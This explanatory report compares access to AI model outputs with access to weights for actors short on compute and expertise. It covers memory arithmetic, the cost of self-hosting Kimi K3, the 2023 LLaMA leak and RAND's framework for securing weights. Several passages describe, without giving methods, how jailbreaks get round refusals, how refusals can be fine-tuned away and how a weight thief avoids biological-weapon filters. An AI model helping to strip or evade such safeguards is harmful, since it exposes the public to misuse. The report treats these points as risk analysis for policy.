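# Model outputs or model weights: which matters more to actors without compute and expertise

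## What outputs and weights each give, and what each demands

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces for any given input. People can use a model through output access or weight access. With output access, somebody else keeps the file and runs it, and the user sends in questions and reads the answers. With weight access, the user has the file. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private, so these are called closed models. Models whose weights anyone can download, such as those from DeepSeek and Alibaba, are called open-weight. Weights can also leak or be stolen. Much of the debate over whether developers should publish weights depends on which kind of access does more for people, firms and governments with little computing power, few engineers and no specialist training,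 whether their intentions are good or bad.

Suppose a person has an ordinary laptop and has never studied machine learning. With an account for a strong closed model, she can type a question a minute after signing up, and the model runs in a remote data centre. With that model's weights file instead, she can do almost nothing, because the file is far too big for her laptop's memory and has no interface for typing questions. If the file belongs to a much smaller model, free software can load it on her laptop. The smaller model will be worse at most things, but unlike an account, it works offline, and nobody can watch her use it or take it away.

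### From an app to a download

In training, a developer runs vast amounts of text through a model and repeatedly adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Inference means running a finished model to get an answer. It costs far less, though the machine still has to hold all the weights in memory. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, the base model, on a small set of examples to make it better at, for instance, drafting contracts or a language the developer neglected. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher), so access to one model's outputs can help produce another model's weights.

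There are intermediate levels of access between the app and the download. One is the API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers, usually at a price per token (a word or part of one). Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, and count every level up to and including fine-tuning through an API as closed. The table follows theirs, with OLMo added as an example of full openness.

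| Level of access | What a user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular app or interface | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's machines | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it themselves | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
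| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Run the training code as well, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Use, change and share all of it | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

Most of what people call open-source AI is only open-weight, because the developer withholds the training data and training code. Someone who wants to run or alter a model hardly needs these, as long as the download is complete. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with all its weights, its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a description of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input.

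Fine-tuning through an API lets customers alter a model using the developer's machines, but they depend entirely on the developer to keep offering it. Bengio and colleagues gave GPT-5 as their example of this kind of access in February 2026. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, according to its list of retirements. The company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May and will stop accepting new jobs from all customers on 6 January 2027. Customers who have already fine-tuned a model can keep using it until OpenAI retires the base model.

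### What only the file allows

The clearest advantage of having the weights is that the model can run without a connection to any outside party. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), open-weight models on local machines reproduced, with meaningful fidelity, the scripts that human experts had written to prepare data from long-running population studies. Where rules forbid sending such records to an outside company, researchers can't use a cloud model on them, even if it is better. Running the models locally required hardware at the top of the consumer range.

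Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most people go for weights, can take a copy down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for many casual users, but anyone who saved the file still has it. A closed model is available only as long as its owner keeps offering it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring its generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. Six months is decent notice for a firm with programmers, but less so for a clinic that paid a contractor to set up its system. Flaws in open-weight models also persist, because a repair reaches only the users who install it, whereas a company can repair a closed model for everybody at once.

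Nobody monitors a model on a private machine, which gives a hospital privacy but also helps a fraudster avoid detection. The provider of a hosted service can log, filter and limit requests, close accounts, and train the model to refuse. Someone who has the weights can train the refusals away, and the other safeguards aren't part of the weights file.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed about 550 papers that mention open models, identified 258 from 2019 to 2024 whose work depended on having weights, and compared them with 137 that used closed models. It grouped what the researchers did into eight uses. Five require the weights: continued pretraining (giving a model new general knowledge from a large body of text), compression, combining models, testing hardware, and various other modifications. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals usually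 require them too, because the APIs that allow either offer only limited control. OpenAI's, for example, accepted a data file of at most 512 MB and a few settings. Only prompting, which is asking questions and reading answers, does not require the weights.

The count of five out of eight is a weaker case for weights than it sounds, because it covers kinds of use and doesn't measure how often anyone wants them. Miller and colleagues left out papers that merely prompted an open model, so their sample cannot show how common prompting is, and prompting is nearly all that the person with the laptop does. Continued pretraining was rare even among researchers who had the weights. About 8% of the papers did it, compared with 67% that fine-tuned a model, and Miller and colleagues tentatively attribute its rarity to the data and computing it takes. Nearly 90% of the papers had authors at academic institutions,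 mostly computer scientists.

People with compute and expertise can still do impressive things with a model's weights. Researchers at Ohio State University built a chemistry dataset and fine-tuned several open models on it, and one of those models outperformed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. To do this, they needed the weights, computing hardware and people who knew chemistry.

### What comes with the answers

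With an account, the user relies on the provider to buy the chips, pay the engineers who keep them running, replace old models with better ones and handle complaints. Someone who downloads the weights takes on all of that. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws with AI, says that open weights remove the API charge but add costs for compute, engineering, maintenance, evaluation and validation. A cheaper model can even raise the total cost if it reports more suspected flaws and fewer of them are real.

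Enthusiasts report much the same. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves. Members valued reliability, privacy, freedom from censorship and the chance to experiment. A steep learning curve, fragmented software and the better performance of closed models deterred people. The discussions end in January 2025, and the software has presumably become easier to use since. Google now publishes versions of its Gemma 4 models for what it calls "zero-setup" use on ordinary computers.

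The gap in performance is harder to close by installing software. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them only several months behind. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of six months to a year, and adds that in practice open models are less useful for general work in theoretical physics. All three estimates are for the best open-weight models, which do not fit on a laptop. A person who depends on a laptop has to use a weaker open model, and so is further behind than these estimates.

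### How much memory a model takes

Whether a given file will run on a given machine is mostly a matter of arithmetic:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, takes 16 GB of memory. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which lowers quality somewhat. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes 4 GB. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule of thumb that inference needs about 20% more memory than the weights alone. That brings the total to a little under 5 GB, so a decent laptop can run the model.

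The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and longer text needs more. The University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* lists this separately from the memory for the weights. For a model with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each, the weights take 2.4 GB, including overhead. Working memory adds 0.4 GB for 4,000 tokens of text, or 11.6 GB for 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. A machine that can answer short questions may therefore run out of memory on a long document.

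Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory needed to hold them. Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, for example, uses about 4 billion parameters per token, but all 26 billion have to be in memory, which takes about 14 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Fine-tuning takes much more memory than inference, although low-rank adaptation (LoRA) greatly reduces the requirement by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged.

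### Three shortages and four kinds of actor

Calling actors "without resources" conflates three shortages that need not occur together: compute (chips and electricity), engineering skill (the ability to install, serve and alter a model), and domain knowledge (knowledge of the task itself, such as medicine, tax law or virology). A hospital has plenty of domain knowledge but perhaps no engineers, while a freelance programmer may have the engineering skill but no chips. *Competition, Innovation, and Research* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, observes that weights alone may not bring large and lasting benefits, which also depend on compute, talent and funding.

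Output access makes up for the first two shortages almost completely. Both kinds of access to the same model provide similar domain knowledge. What the model has learned about medicine is stored in its weights, but people can use it only through the model's answers, and someone with the weights reads the same answers as someone with an account. The answers differ when safeguards withhold one, or when someone fine-tunes the model on better material, which itself requires domain knowledge. Either way, a novice can't easily tell a correct answer from a plausible one.

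In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort potential users of a powerful open-weight model into four tiers. They wrote it for Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone. They rely on ready-made software and on published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.
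- Skilled developers have a single machine of the serious sort, and use public tools for LoRA, other fine-tuning and the direct editing of models.
- Professional teams can fine-tune a model in full and build larger systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and compute comparable to a developer's own.

This scheme takes little account of domain knowledge. A virologist with a laptop and a teenager both count as ordinary users, though the same model may be useful to them to very different degrees. The tiers also interact. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, which an ordinary user then only has to download. Tse and colleagues consider this interaction more important than any single tier. For the very largest models, they expect the risk to stay concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning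 those models takes substantial compute and expertise.

### Available, accessible and hosted

Publishing a model's weights makes it available, but not necessarily accessible, the term Solaiman and colleagues use for whether people can actually use a model. They divide accessibility into resourcing (whether the user can afford the hardware or the tokens), technical usability (whether there is an interface or the user must write code) and utility (whether the model handles the user's language, for instance). By these tests, a closed model can easily be more accessible than an open-weight one. In early 2025, anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the strongest open-weight models, but running it took at least $200,000 worth of chips. Anyone with a browser could use GPT-4, even though its weights were not available.

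In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a talk to an audience interested in AI safety, Solaiman (2025) asked who had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one with their own code. Far fewer had hosted one. Solaiman pointed out that a text box is also easy to use for people who intend harm, such as the man who worked on his plan with ChatGPT before blowing up a Cybertruck in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. Not everyone has access to a text box, however, because providers can refuse users by age or by country. NTIA raised the possibility that providers might also cut off start-ups that threaten to compete with them.

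The distinction between output access and weight access blurs when a third party runs an open-weight model on its own chips and sells the outputs. Llama 3.1 405B was sold this way at $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens. A customer of such a host needs no hardware or engineers and sees only outputs, and the host can log her queries and close her account. In these respects she has output access, even though the model counts as open. In an intermediate arrangement, the customer rents chips by the hour and runs the model on them herself. This solves the compute problem for as long as she can pay, but she still has to do the engineering.

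No single company can withdraw a hosted open-weight model, whereas a closed model's owner can. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 providers listed on AI Ping, a service that measures and routes requests between hosts, and found that 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model in late 2025. A customer turned away by one can try another. Competition also lowers the price. In the paper's sample, picking the right host cut the cost of one Alibaba model, Qwen3-32B, by 37.8% compared with buying direct. Li and colleagues belong to the AI Ping team and so have an interest in finding that routing is worthwhile, but the spread between hosts is plausible. The drawback of having several hosts is that those advertising the same model differ in speed, in how much text they accept, in the safety filters they add and in how heavily they quantise, and a user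 who sees only answers cannot easily check what she is getting.

### Marginal risk

Someone who does harm with a model could sometimes have done the same harm with a search engine, in which case releasing the model made no difference. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) therefore proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning how much they increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. The corresponding measure for one person and one task is uplift, which is how much better the person does with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

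How much publishing a model's weights adds depends mostly on the baseline used for comparison. If the model's outputs are already free through an app, publishing the weights gives an ordinary user only what the app's safeguards were blocking and what offline use allows. If the outputs were never available, publication adds everything the model can do, for anyone able to run it. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse, and expected this to change as models and defences improved. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't systematically measure models against such baselines.

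Bengio and colleagues point out that the definition is awkward because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If each of ten successive releases raised some risk by 2% over its predecessor, each would pass as negligible, but together they would raise the risk by 22%.

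## Kimi K3: a free model that few can run

Moonshot AI, a laboratory in Beijing, began selling access to its largest model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. For the eleven days in between, the public had access to K3's outputs but not its weights. The weights are free, but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 350 times as many as an 8-billion-parameter model, which a decent laptop can run.

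Anyone who could run K3 had something close to the best AI then on sale. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI conceded that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it called the most powerful closed models, but the gap was small on many tests. According to the model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, the model scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, it scored 56 with tools, against 63 for Claude Fable 5.

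### Why the whole file has to be in memory

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights belong to small networks called experts, and nearly every layer has 896 of them. When a token reaches one of these layers, a component called the router scores the experts and sends the token to 16 of them. Two shared experts and the rest of the layer always run. The model uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, which is under 4% of its total.

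The rest must still stay in memory, because the router chooses experts only when each token arrives, and the next token may need different ones. If the router chose at random, 100 tokens would use about 84% of the experts in a layer, and 250 tokens about 99%. Real routers use some experts more than others, but Moonshot trained K3 to spread the work fairly evenly, so a paragraph or two of text will use most of the weights.

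Keeping the weights on a disk and reading them only when needed would make the model slow. The 104 billion parameters needed for each token take up 52 GB at 4 bits each. A drive that reads 10 GB a second would need about five seconds to fetch them, so a 500-token answer would take more than forty minutes.

Ordinary server memory is faster than a disk and cheaper than the memory on AI chips. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on Hugging Face, proposes holding the model in the memory of an old server with two AMD processors, helped by a graphics card. The server's sixteen memory channels deliver at most roughly 400 GB a second, which would limit the processors alone to about eight tokens a second. A patient hobbyist might accept that speed, at least for short questions.

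### Eight chips at the very least

At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 TB, but Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured the download at about 1.56 TB. The files are larger because the format adds a scaling factor for every group of 32 weights, and Moonshot left some parts of the model, including the attention layers and the shared experts, at higher precision, as the configuration details in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* show.

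AI servers usually hold eight chips. Nvidia's B200 chip has 192 GB of memory and its successor, the B300, has 288 GB:

8 × 192 GB = 1,536 GB, which is 25 GB too little

8 × 288 GB = 2,304 GB, which leaves 743 GB free

A server with eight B200s costs far more than most companies can afford, and its memory is still too small to hold Kimi K3. The shortfall is less than 2% of the model's file size, but a firm that owns one such server needs a second to run the model.

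K3 can run on older chips, but it needs more of them. *Kimi K3*, a page in the documentation for SGLang, a free program for serving large models, lists how many chips of each type a deployment needs. The last column shows the rent, calculated by multiplying those numbers by the hourly rates that the rental company Nebius introduced on 1 October, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

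| Chip | Memory per chip | Number of chips | Total memory | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 2,560 GB | $144.00 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 2,256 GB | $86.40 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 16 | 3,072 GB | $136.00 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 | 2,304 GB | $76.00 |

Although the B300 is the most expensive chip to rent, it is the cheapest way to run K3. Prices differ a lot between companies. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s in July for $64 an hour.

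A server needs memory for each conversation as well as for the model's weights. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of another free serving program, K3 "can barely fit" in a server with eight B300s. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, tested such a server by replaying recorded coding sessions. The median turn had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. The memory left after loading the weights held 3.25 million tokens, and total output stopped rising beyond about eight simultaneous sessions. With more sessions, the server had to remove saved text from memory to make room, then process it again when it was needed. It could reuse less than 10% of its input, although 95% was possible in theory.

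A machine that rents for $76 an hour serves about eight busy coding agents. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more AI chips, because it runs more efficiently when many chips share a fast connection. At Nebius's rate, 64 B300s cost $608 an hour, or about $444,000 a month.

The engineering is also a barrier. Someone with the right server could start the model by copying one command from vLLM's setup guide, *Kimi K3*, but the guide recommends several connected servers for production traffic. It also warns that two mismatched settings on AMD chips can corrupt the model's output without producing an error, and that K3 sometimes formats a request to a tool in a way that its own software fails to read. An engineer would test for these faults, but a novice would get bad answers and perhaps blame the model. The work can go quickly for professionals. Hyperstack's engineers had K3 answering questions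 eleven minutes after starting the software, on H100s, which vLLM's documentation did not list.

### How much use would justify the chips

Moonshot's API charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. The simplest break-even counts output alone:

break-even output = monthly cost of running the model ÷ price per output token

At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, eight chips cost 8 × $5 × 730 hours = $29,200 a month, which would buy 1.9 billion output tokens from the API. Real rents are higher. Thunder Compute (2026) collected on-demand prices for the B300 in October, from $7.10 an hour at Modal to $17.80 at Amazon's cloud, with Nebius at $9.50. The last row of the table adds two engineers to keep the system running, at an assumed $15,000 a month each, which is modest for a service that people expect to work day and night. The last column uses the price of K3.1 Pro,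 the version that followed in October.

| Cost basis | Monthly cost | Break-even output at $15 per million | Break-even output at $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed $5 per chip-hour | $29,200 | 1.9 billion tokens | 2.9 billion tokens |
| Modal, $7.10 | $41,464 | 2.8 billion | 4.1 billion |
| Nebius, $9.50 | $55,480 | 3.7 billion | 5.5 billion |
| Amazon, $17.80 | $103,952 | 6.9 billion | 10.4 billion |
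| Nebius plus two engineers | $85,480 | 5.7 billion | 8.5 billion |

Suppose a typical question is 1,000 tokens long and the answer, including the model's reasoning, is 2,000. Through the API, that exchange costs 3.3 cents. The $85,480 in the last row would pay for 2.6 million such exchanges a month. In a firm of 100 people, each employee would have to ask about 850 questions a day, weekends included, before the firm's own server was cheaper.

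Coding agents change the calculation because they read far more than they write. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for input that it has recently processed and can reuse, and says that this covers more than 90% of input in coding work. Chen and colleagues recorded a median of 65 turns per session. With 90% of input reused, 65 turns of the median size they recorded would cost about $5.70, and output would make up only 8% of the bill. To match Moonshot's price, the server and its two engineers would have to handle about 15,000 sessions a month. If eight sessions run at a time, around the clock, each can take 23 minutes, or about 21 seconds a turn, which seems feasible. If the agents run only in office hours, each turn has to finish in about five seconds, which is too little for an agent that tests its code between turns.

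Self-hosting K3 can therefore be cheaper than the API for a firm whose agents run day and night. A firm that needs it only during the day can switch off a rented server in the evening, but it still has to pay its engineers and may not get the server back in the morning. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November that all the chips Nvidia had supplied to cloud companies were in use, according to *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

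### Cheaper answers, dearer chips

Everyone else can buy K3's outputs from Moonshot or from a third-party host. Competition between hosts did not lower the price at first. Chen and colleagues found that three days after the weights came out, every host listed on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, charged at least Moonshot's own $3 and $15. Hardware costs probably explain much of this, and the licence may have contributed. Thunder Compute reports that a company that sells access to K3 and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot.

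Customers who can wait pay less. Doubleword's *Kimi K3*, a host's price list, shows the usual prices for immediate answers, $2.15 and $11.25 for delayed ones, and half the usual input price for jobs that may take up to 24 hours. A small firm sorting old invoices overnight can get K3 at a discount it wouldn't get by running its own server.

Moonshot then undercut K3 itself. It put K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October at $2 for input and $10 for output, a third less than K3, and released the weights on 4 November, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports. The new model is the same size, so it needs the same hardware. API customers could switch to a better and cheaper model on the day it appeared, while a firm running K3 itself on rented chips had to wait twelve days, download another enormous file and test it, and its rent stayed the same.

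Kress said that token prices across the market had fallen by almost 60% since May, while B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since the chip's launch. If token prices kept falling at that pace for a year, a dollar would buy about six times as many tokens. Nvidia wants investors to believe that demand is strong, which is a reason for caution about its figures. An average price can also fall because customers move to smaller models, so the token figure does not measure how the price of a fixed level of ability changed. The K3.1 Pro price cut is better evidence of that, although it concerns only one company.

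The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also found that rents had risen since January, by 120% for B200s and 35% for H100s, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Contract prices for B300s then fell 10% in November, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*.

Output can get cheaper while chips get more expensive because hosts get more tokens out of each chip. They run one customer's work during another's quiet hours, and they improve their software. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. vLLM's developers found that this raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on sixteen chips. They also published the small model, so anyone running K3 can get the same gain if they employ someone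 who can install it.

Nobody knows exactly what share of open-weight use goes through hosts, because nobody counts the tokens generated on private machines. Andreessen Horowitz used OpenRouter traffic to gauge demand but cautioned that it gives only a partial view. K3 needs so much hardware that almost everyone who uses it must be a customer of Moonshot or another host, with output access to a model whose weights are public.

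### Which firms gain from running it themselves

Large hosting companies gain the most from the weights because they already have the chips, the engineers and enough customers to keep both busy. Their customers benefit indirectly because they have more than one seller to choose from.

Among firms that would run K3 for their own staff, those with constant heavy use have the best financial case for doing so, and buying chips may suit them better than renting. A B300 system, presumably one with eight chips, sells for about $600,000 outside China, according to IT之家, which cites the *Financial Times*. That equals eleven months' rent at Nebius's rate, before electricity and repairs. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* points out that big companies can also lock in supplies through long-term contracts, while start-ups and small cloud providers have less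 bargaining power and may pay more. The savings from owning chips therefore go mostly to firms that already had money.

Price matters less to a firm that cannot send its data to anyone else. A hospital with that restriction has to choose between an $85,000 monthly bill for K3 and a weaker model on a cheaper machine. The licence also lets firms retrain K3 on their own material, though few without a team of specialists would know how.

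### What fits on one card

Most people use "running AI locally" to mean running a weaker model on a cheaper machine. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a graphics card for workstations, has 96 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, with 20% added to the size of the weights for overhead, it can hold a model of roughly 160 billion parameters, under 6% of the size of K3. Nvidia lists the card at $16,000, up from about $8,565 when it launched in March 2025, according to The New Indian Express. That would buy about 2,800 of the K3 coding sessions described above, enough for one a day for more than seven years.

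Lee and colleagues studied hobbyists on r/LocalLLaMA, who found that open models could beat closed ones at niche tasks. Some had other reasons for running models themselves. One member's workflows had broken when a company changed its API without notice. Another used language models in therapy and needed to keep patients' information private. Many wanted models with the refusals removed, for uses ranging from horror stories to erotic role-play.

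They disagreed about whether running models at home saves money. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens locally had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest API. Another calculated that an Apple computer with an M4 chip would have to run at its limit for six years before it was cheaper than using OpenAI's models. The first calculation leaves out the price of the hardware and assumes there is enough work to keep it in constant use. At a saving of $380 per 8 billion tokens, a $16,000 card would pay for itself after about 340 billion tokens, far more than one person is likely to need. The first calculation makes sense for somebody who already owns a good graphics card for games.

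Volunteers have made local models easier to use. One developer built PocketPal, an app that runs a small model on a phone, and published its code after other members showed interest. But members found commercial APIs cheaper for very long documents and heavy workloads, and some preferred closed models for languages that open ones handled badly.

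## Leaked and stolen weights: who could use them

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them. Vice described this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company would continue with open research.

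LLaMA was tiny compared with Kimi K3, and its size determined who could use it. At 16 bits per parameter, the 13-billion-parameter version took 26 GB, too much for most laptops. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, published llama.cpp, a free program that quantised the weights to 4 bits. This reduced the same model to just under 8 GB, so that an Apple laptop could run it. Gerganov wrote in his notes that he had "hacked" the program together in an evening and did not know whether it worked, the programmer Simon Willison later recalled.

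Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described running the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on his laptop the next morning. In Meta's paper, that model outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Even someone who had GPT-3's weights would have needed several chips costing $8,000 or more each to run it. On 12 March another developer ran the smallest LLaMA model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, with 4 GB of memory, and on 13 March a third ran it on a phone. The Pi took 10 seconds per token and the phone 26, so a 100-word answer would have taken about 22 minutes on the Pi and almost an hour on the phone.

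A group at Stanford then released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Replicate (2023), a company that hosts models, published what it called a partial list of one week's LLaMA projects and thought the number of projects was ridiculous.

Skilled people did all this quickly. Willison's laptop had 64 GB of memory, and he warned in his setup notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, that the newest version of the Python programming language wouldn't work because one component did not yet support it. ChatGPT, meanwhile, had been free to use since November 2022. Willison was thrilled by the leaked weights, but the week before, he had used ChatGPT, which he could reach only through its outputs, to learn enough of an unfamiliar programming language to finish a project in under an hour.

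The leak added the ability to use the model without supervision. Willison thought that companies like OpenAI had provided a thin layer of defence against spam, romance scams and automated radicalisation, and that this defence was gone once people could run such models at home. Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, in July 2023, so the leak gave the public a model of this kind about four months early, unless the leak contributed to Meta's change of policy.

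### RAND's case for guarding the weights

A stolen copy of a leading closed model would be a far larger file, and its developer would have published far less about it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND explains why a thief would want this file more than anything else an AI company owns. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, 14 of them from leading AI companies.

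Weights are the product of costly computing (an estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra), data and methods, and someone who steals the file avoids all of those costs. According to RAND, the thief would still need only computing power for inference, which it put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together. Weights are also easier to guard than the architecture or the training data, because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers, while an engineer can remember an architecture and much of the data comes from public sources.

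A thief with little compute or expertise would gain less from stolen know-how than from stolen weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, points out that only those with the chips, data and engineers to train a model can use a secret training method, although a thief without them could sell it. A weights file can be used without further research.

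Sella Nevo, who led the first RAND study, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that the money and skill needed to run a model are small compared with the cost of producing its weights. That is true, but someone with $5,000 was never going to train a model, so she has to compare the running costs with her savings instead.

RAND's figure of half a cent per thousand tokens also assumes a busy service that shares its chips among many customers. A person who rents the cheapest server that can hold Kimi K3, at $76 an hour, and gets 100 tokens a second from it would pay 21 cents per thousand tokens, about forty times as much. She would also pay for the server while she reads the answers.

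### Who could take them

The usual argument that stolen weights do little for weak actors begins with who can steal them. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation.

| Class of attacker | Comparable effort | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
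| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state agencies, in standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, have much less money and expertise than a syndicate, but they already have access. RAND put the two in the same class because robust protection against either takes a similar investment. Each class has a matching security level, which a company reaches when it can probably stop attackers of that class. For the fifth level, RAND said only that a company could plausibly claim to stop them.

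On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with security assessments. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, but it fits what Anthropic wrote about itself in a February risk report. Anthropic believed that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its more capable models, except for sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that after the newspaper's story, Anthropic said countering state-backed threats needed more investment, and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection.

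States are therefore the most likely thieves, but a company just below level 3 might also lose its weights to a criminal group with a million dollars. RAND also defined its attacker classes in 2024, when an operation that required the work of ten professionals still needed ten people. Anthropic (2026), in a threat report covering attacks from December 2025 to August 2026, found that AI had removed much of the difference in labour and tools between state operations and individuals. This does not prove that an individual could now steal a leading model's weights, but a scale that measures attackers by headcount probably understates what smaller ones can do.

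The known leaks did not require a major hacking operation. RAND counted one certain case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked, Meta's LLaMA, and one arguable case, a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had given LLaMA to approved applicants, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. A developer that shares its weights with outsiders relies on all of them not to leak the weights.

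No AI company seems to have announced the theft of a current leading model's weights, and the December reports describe a weakness rather than a break-in. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### Who could run them

Someone who stole a model's weights could not easily compete with the company they stole from. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to sell a stolen model's outputs more cheaply than OpenAI. If OpenAI had been withholding the model, it could release it and charge less than the thief.

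Many other uses need far fewer chips than a public service does. Anyone who could afford to steal a model could probably afford to run it for their own use. A syndicate that spent $1 million on the theft could rent an eight-chip server for about eighteen months with another $1 million, and an insider on a good salary could afford to rent one for a few weekends. Both examples assume that the stolen model is no larger than K3, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models.

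A few weekends of rented computing time might be enough for the worst kinds of misuse. In its February report, Anthropic considered how someone without training might use a model to help make a biological weapon. It expected such a person to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, though it was not certain that a single session would be useless. Sixty one-hour rentals at $76 each would cost $4,560. On Anthropic's own service, automatic filters check questions and answers about biological weapons, so anyone who wants sustained help has to get past them repeatedly. A thief would face only the model's trained refusals. Nevo and Banerjee both expect the thief to remove these by fine-tuning, though that takes chips and skill for a model of K3's size.

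A shortage of chips is much better at preventing mass use of a stolen model than small-scale but very harmful use. It also does little to stop a fraud ring that needs a few thousand good answers a day.

### Getting the file to work

Gerganov could write llama.cpp in an evening partly because Meta had published LLaMA's code and a paper describing the model. A thief who took only the weights of a closed model would lack its code, a description of it, and any software built to serve it.

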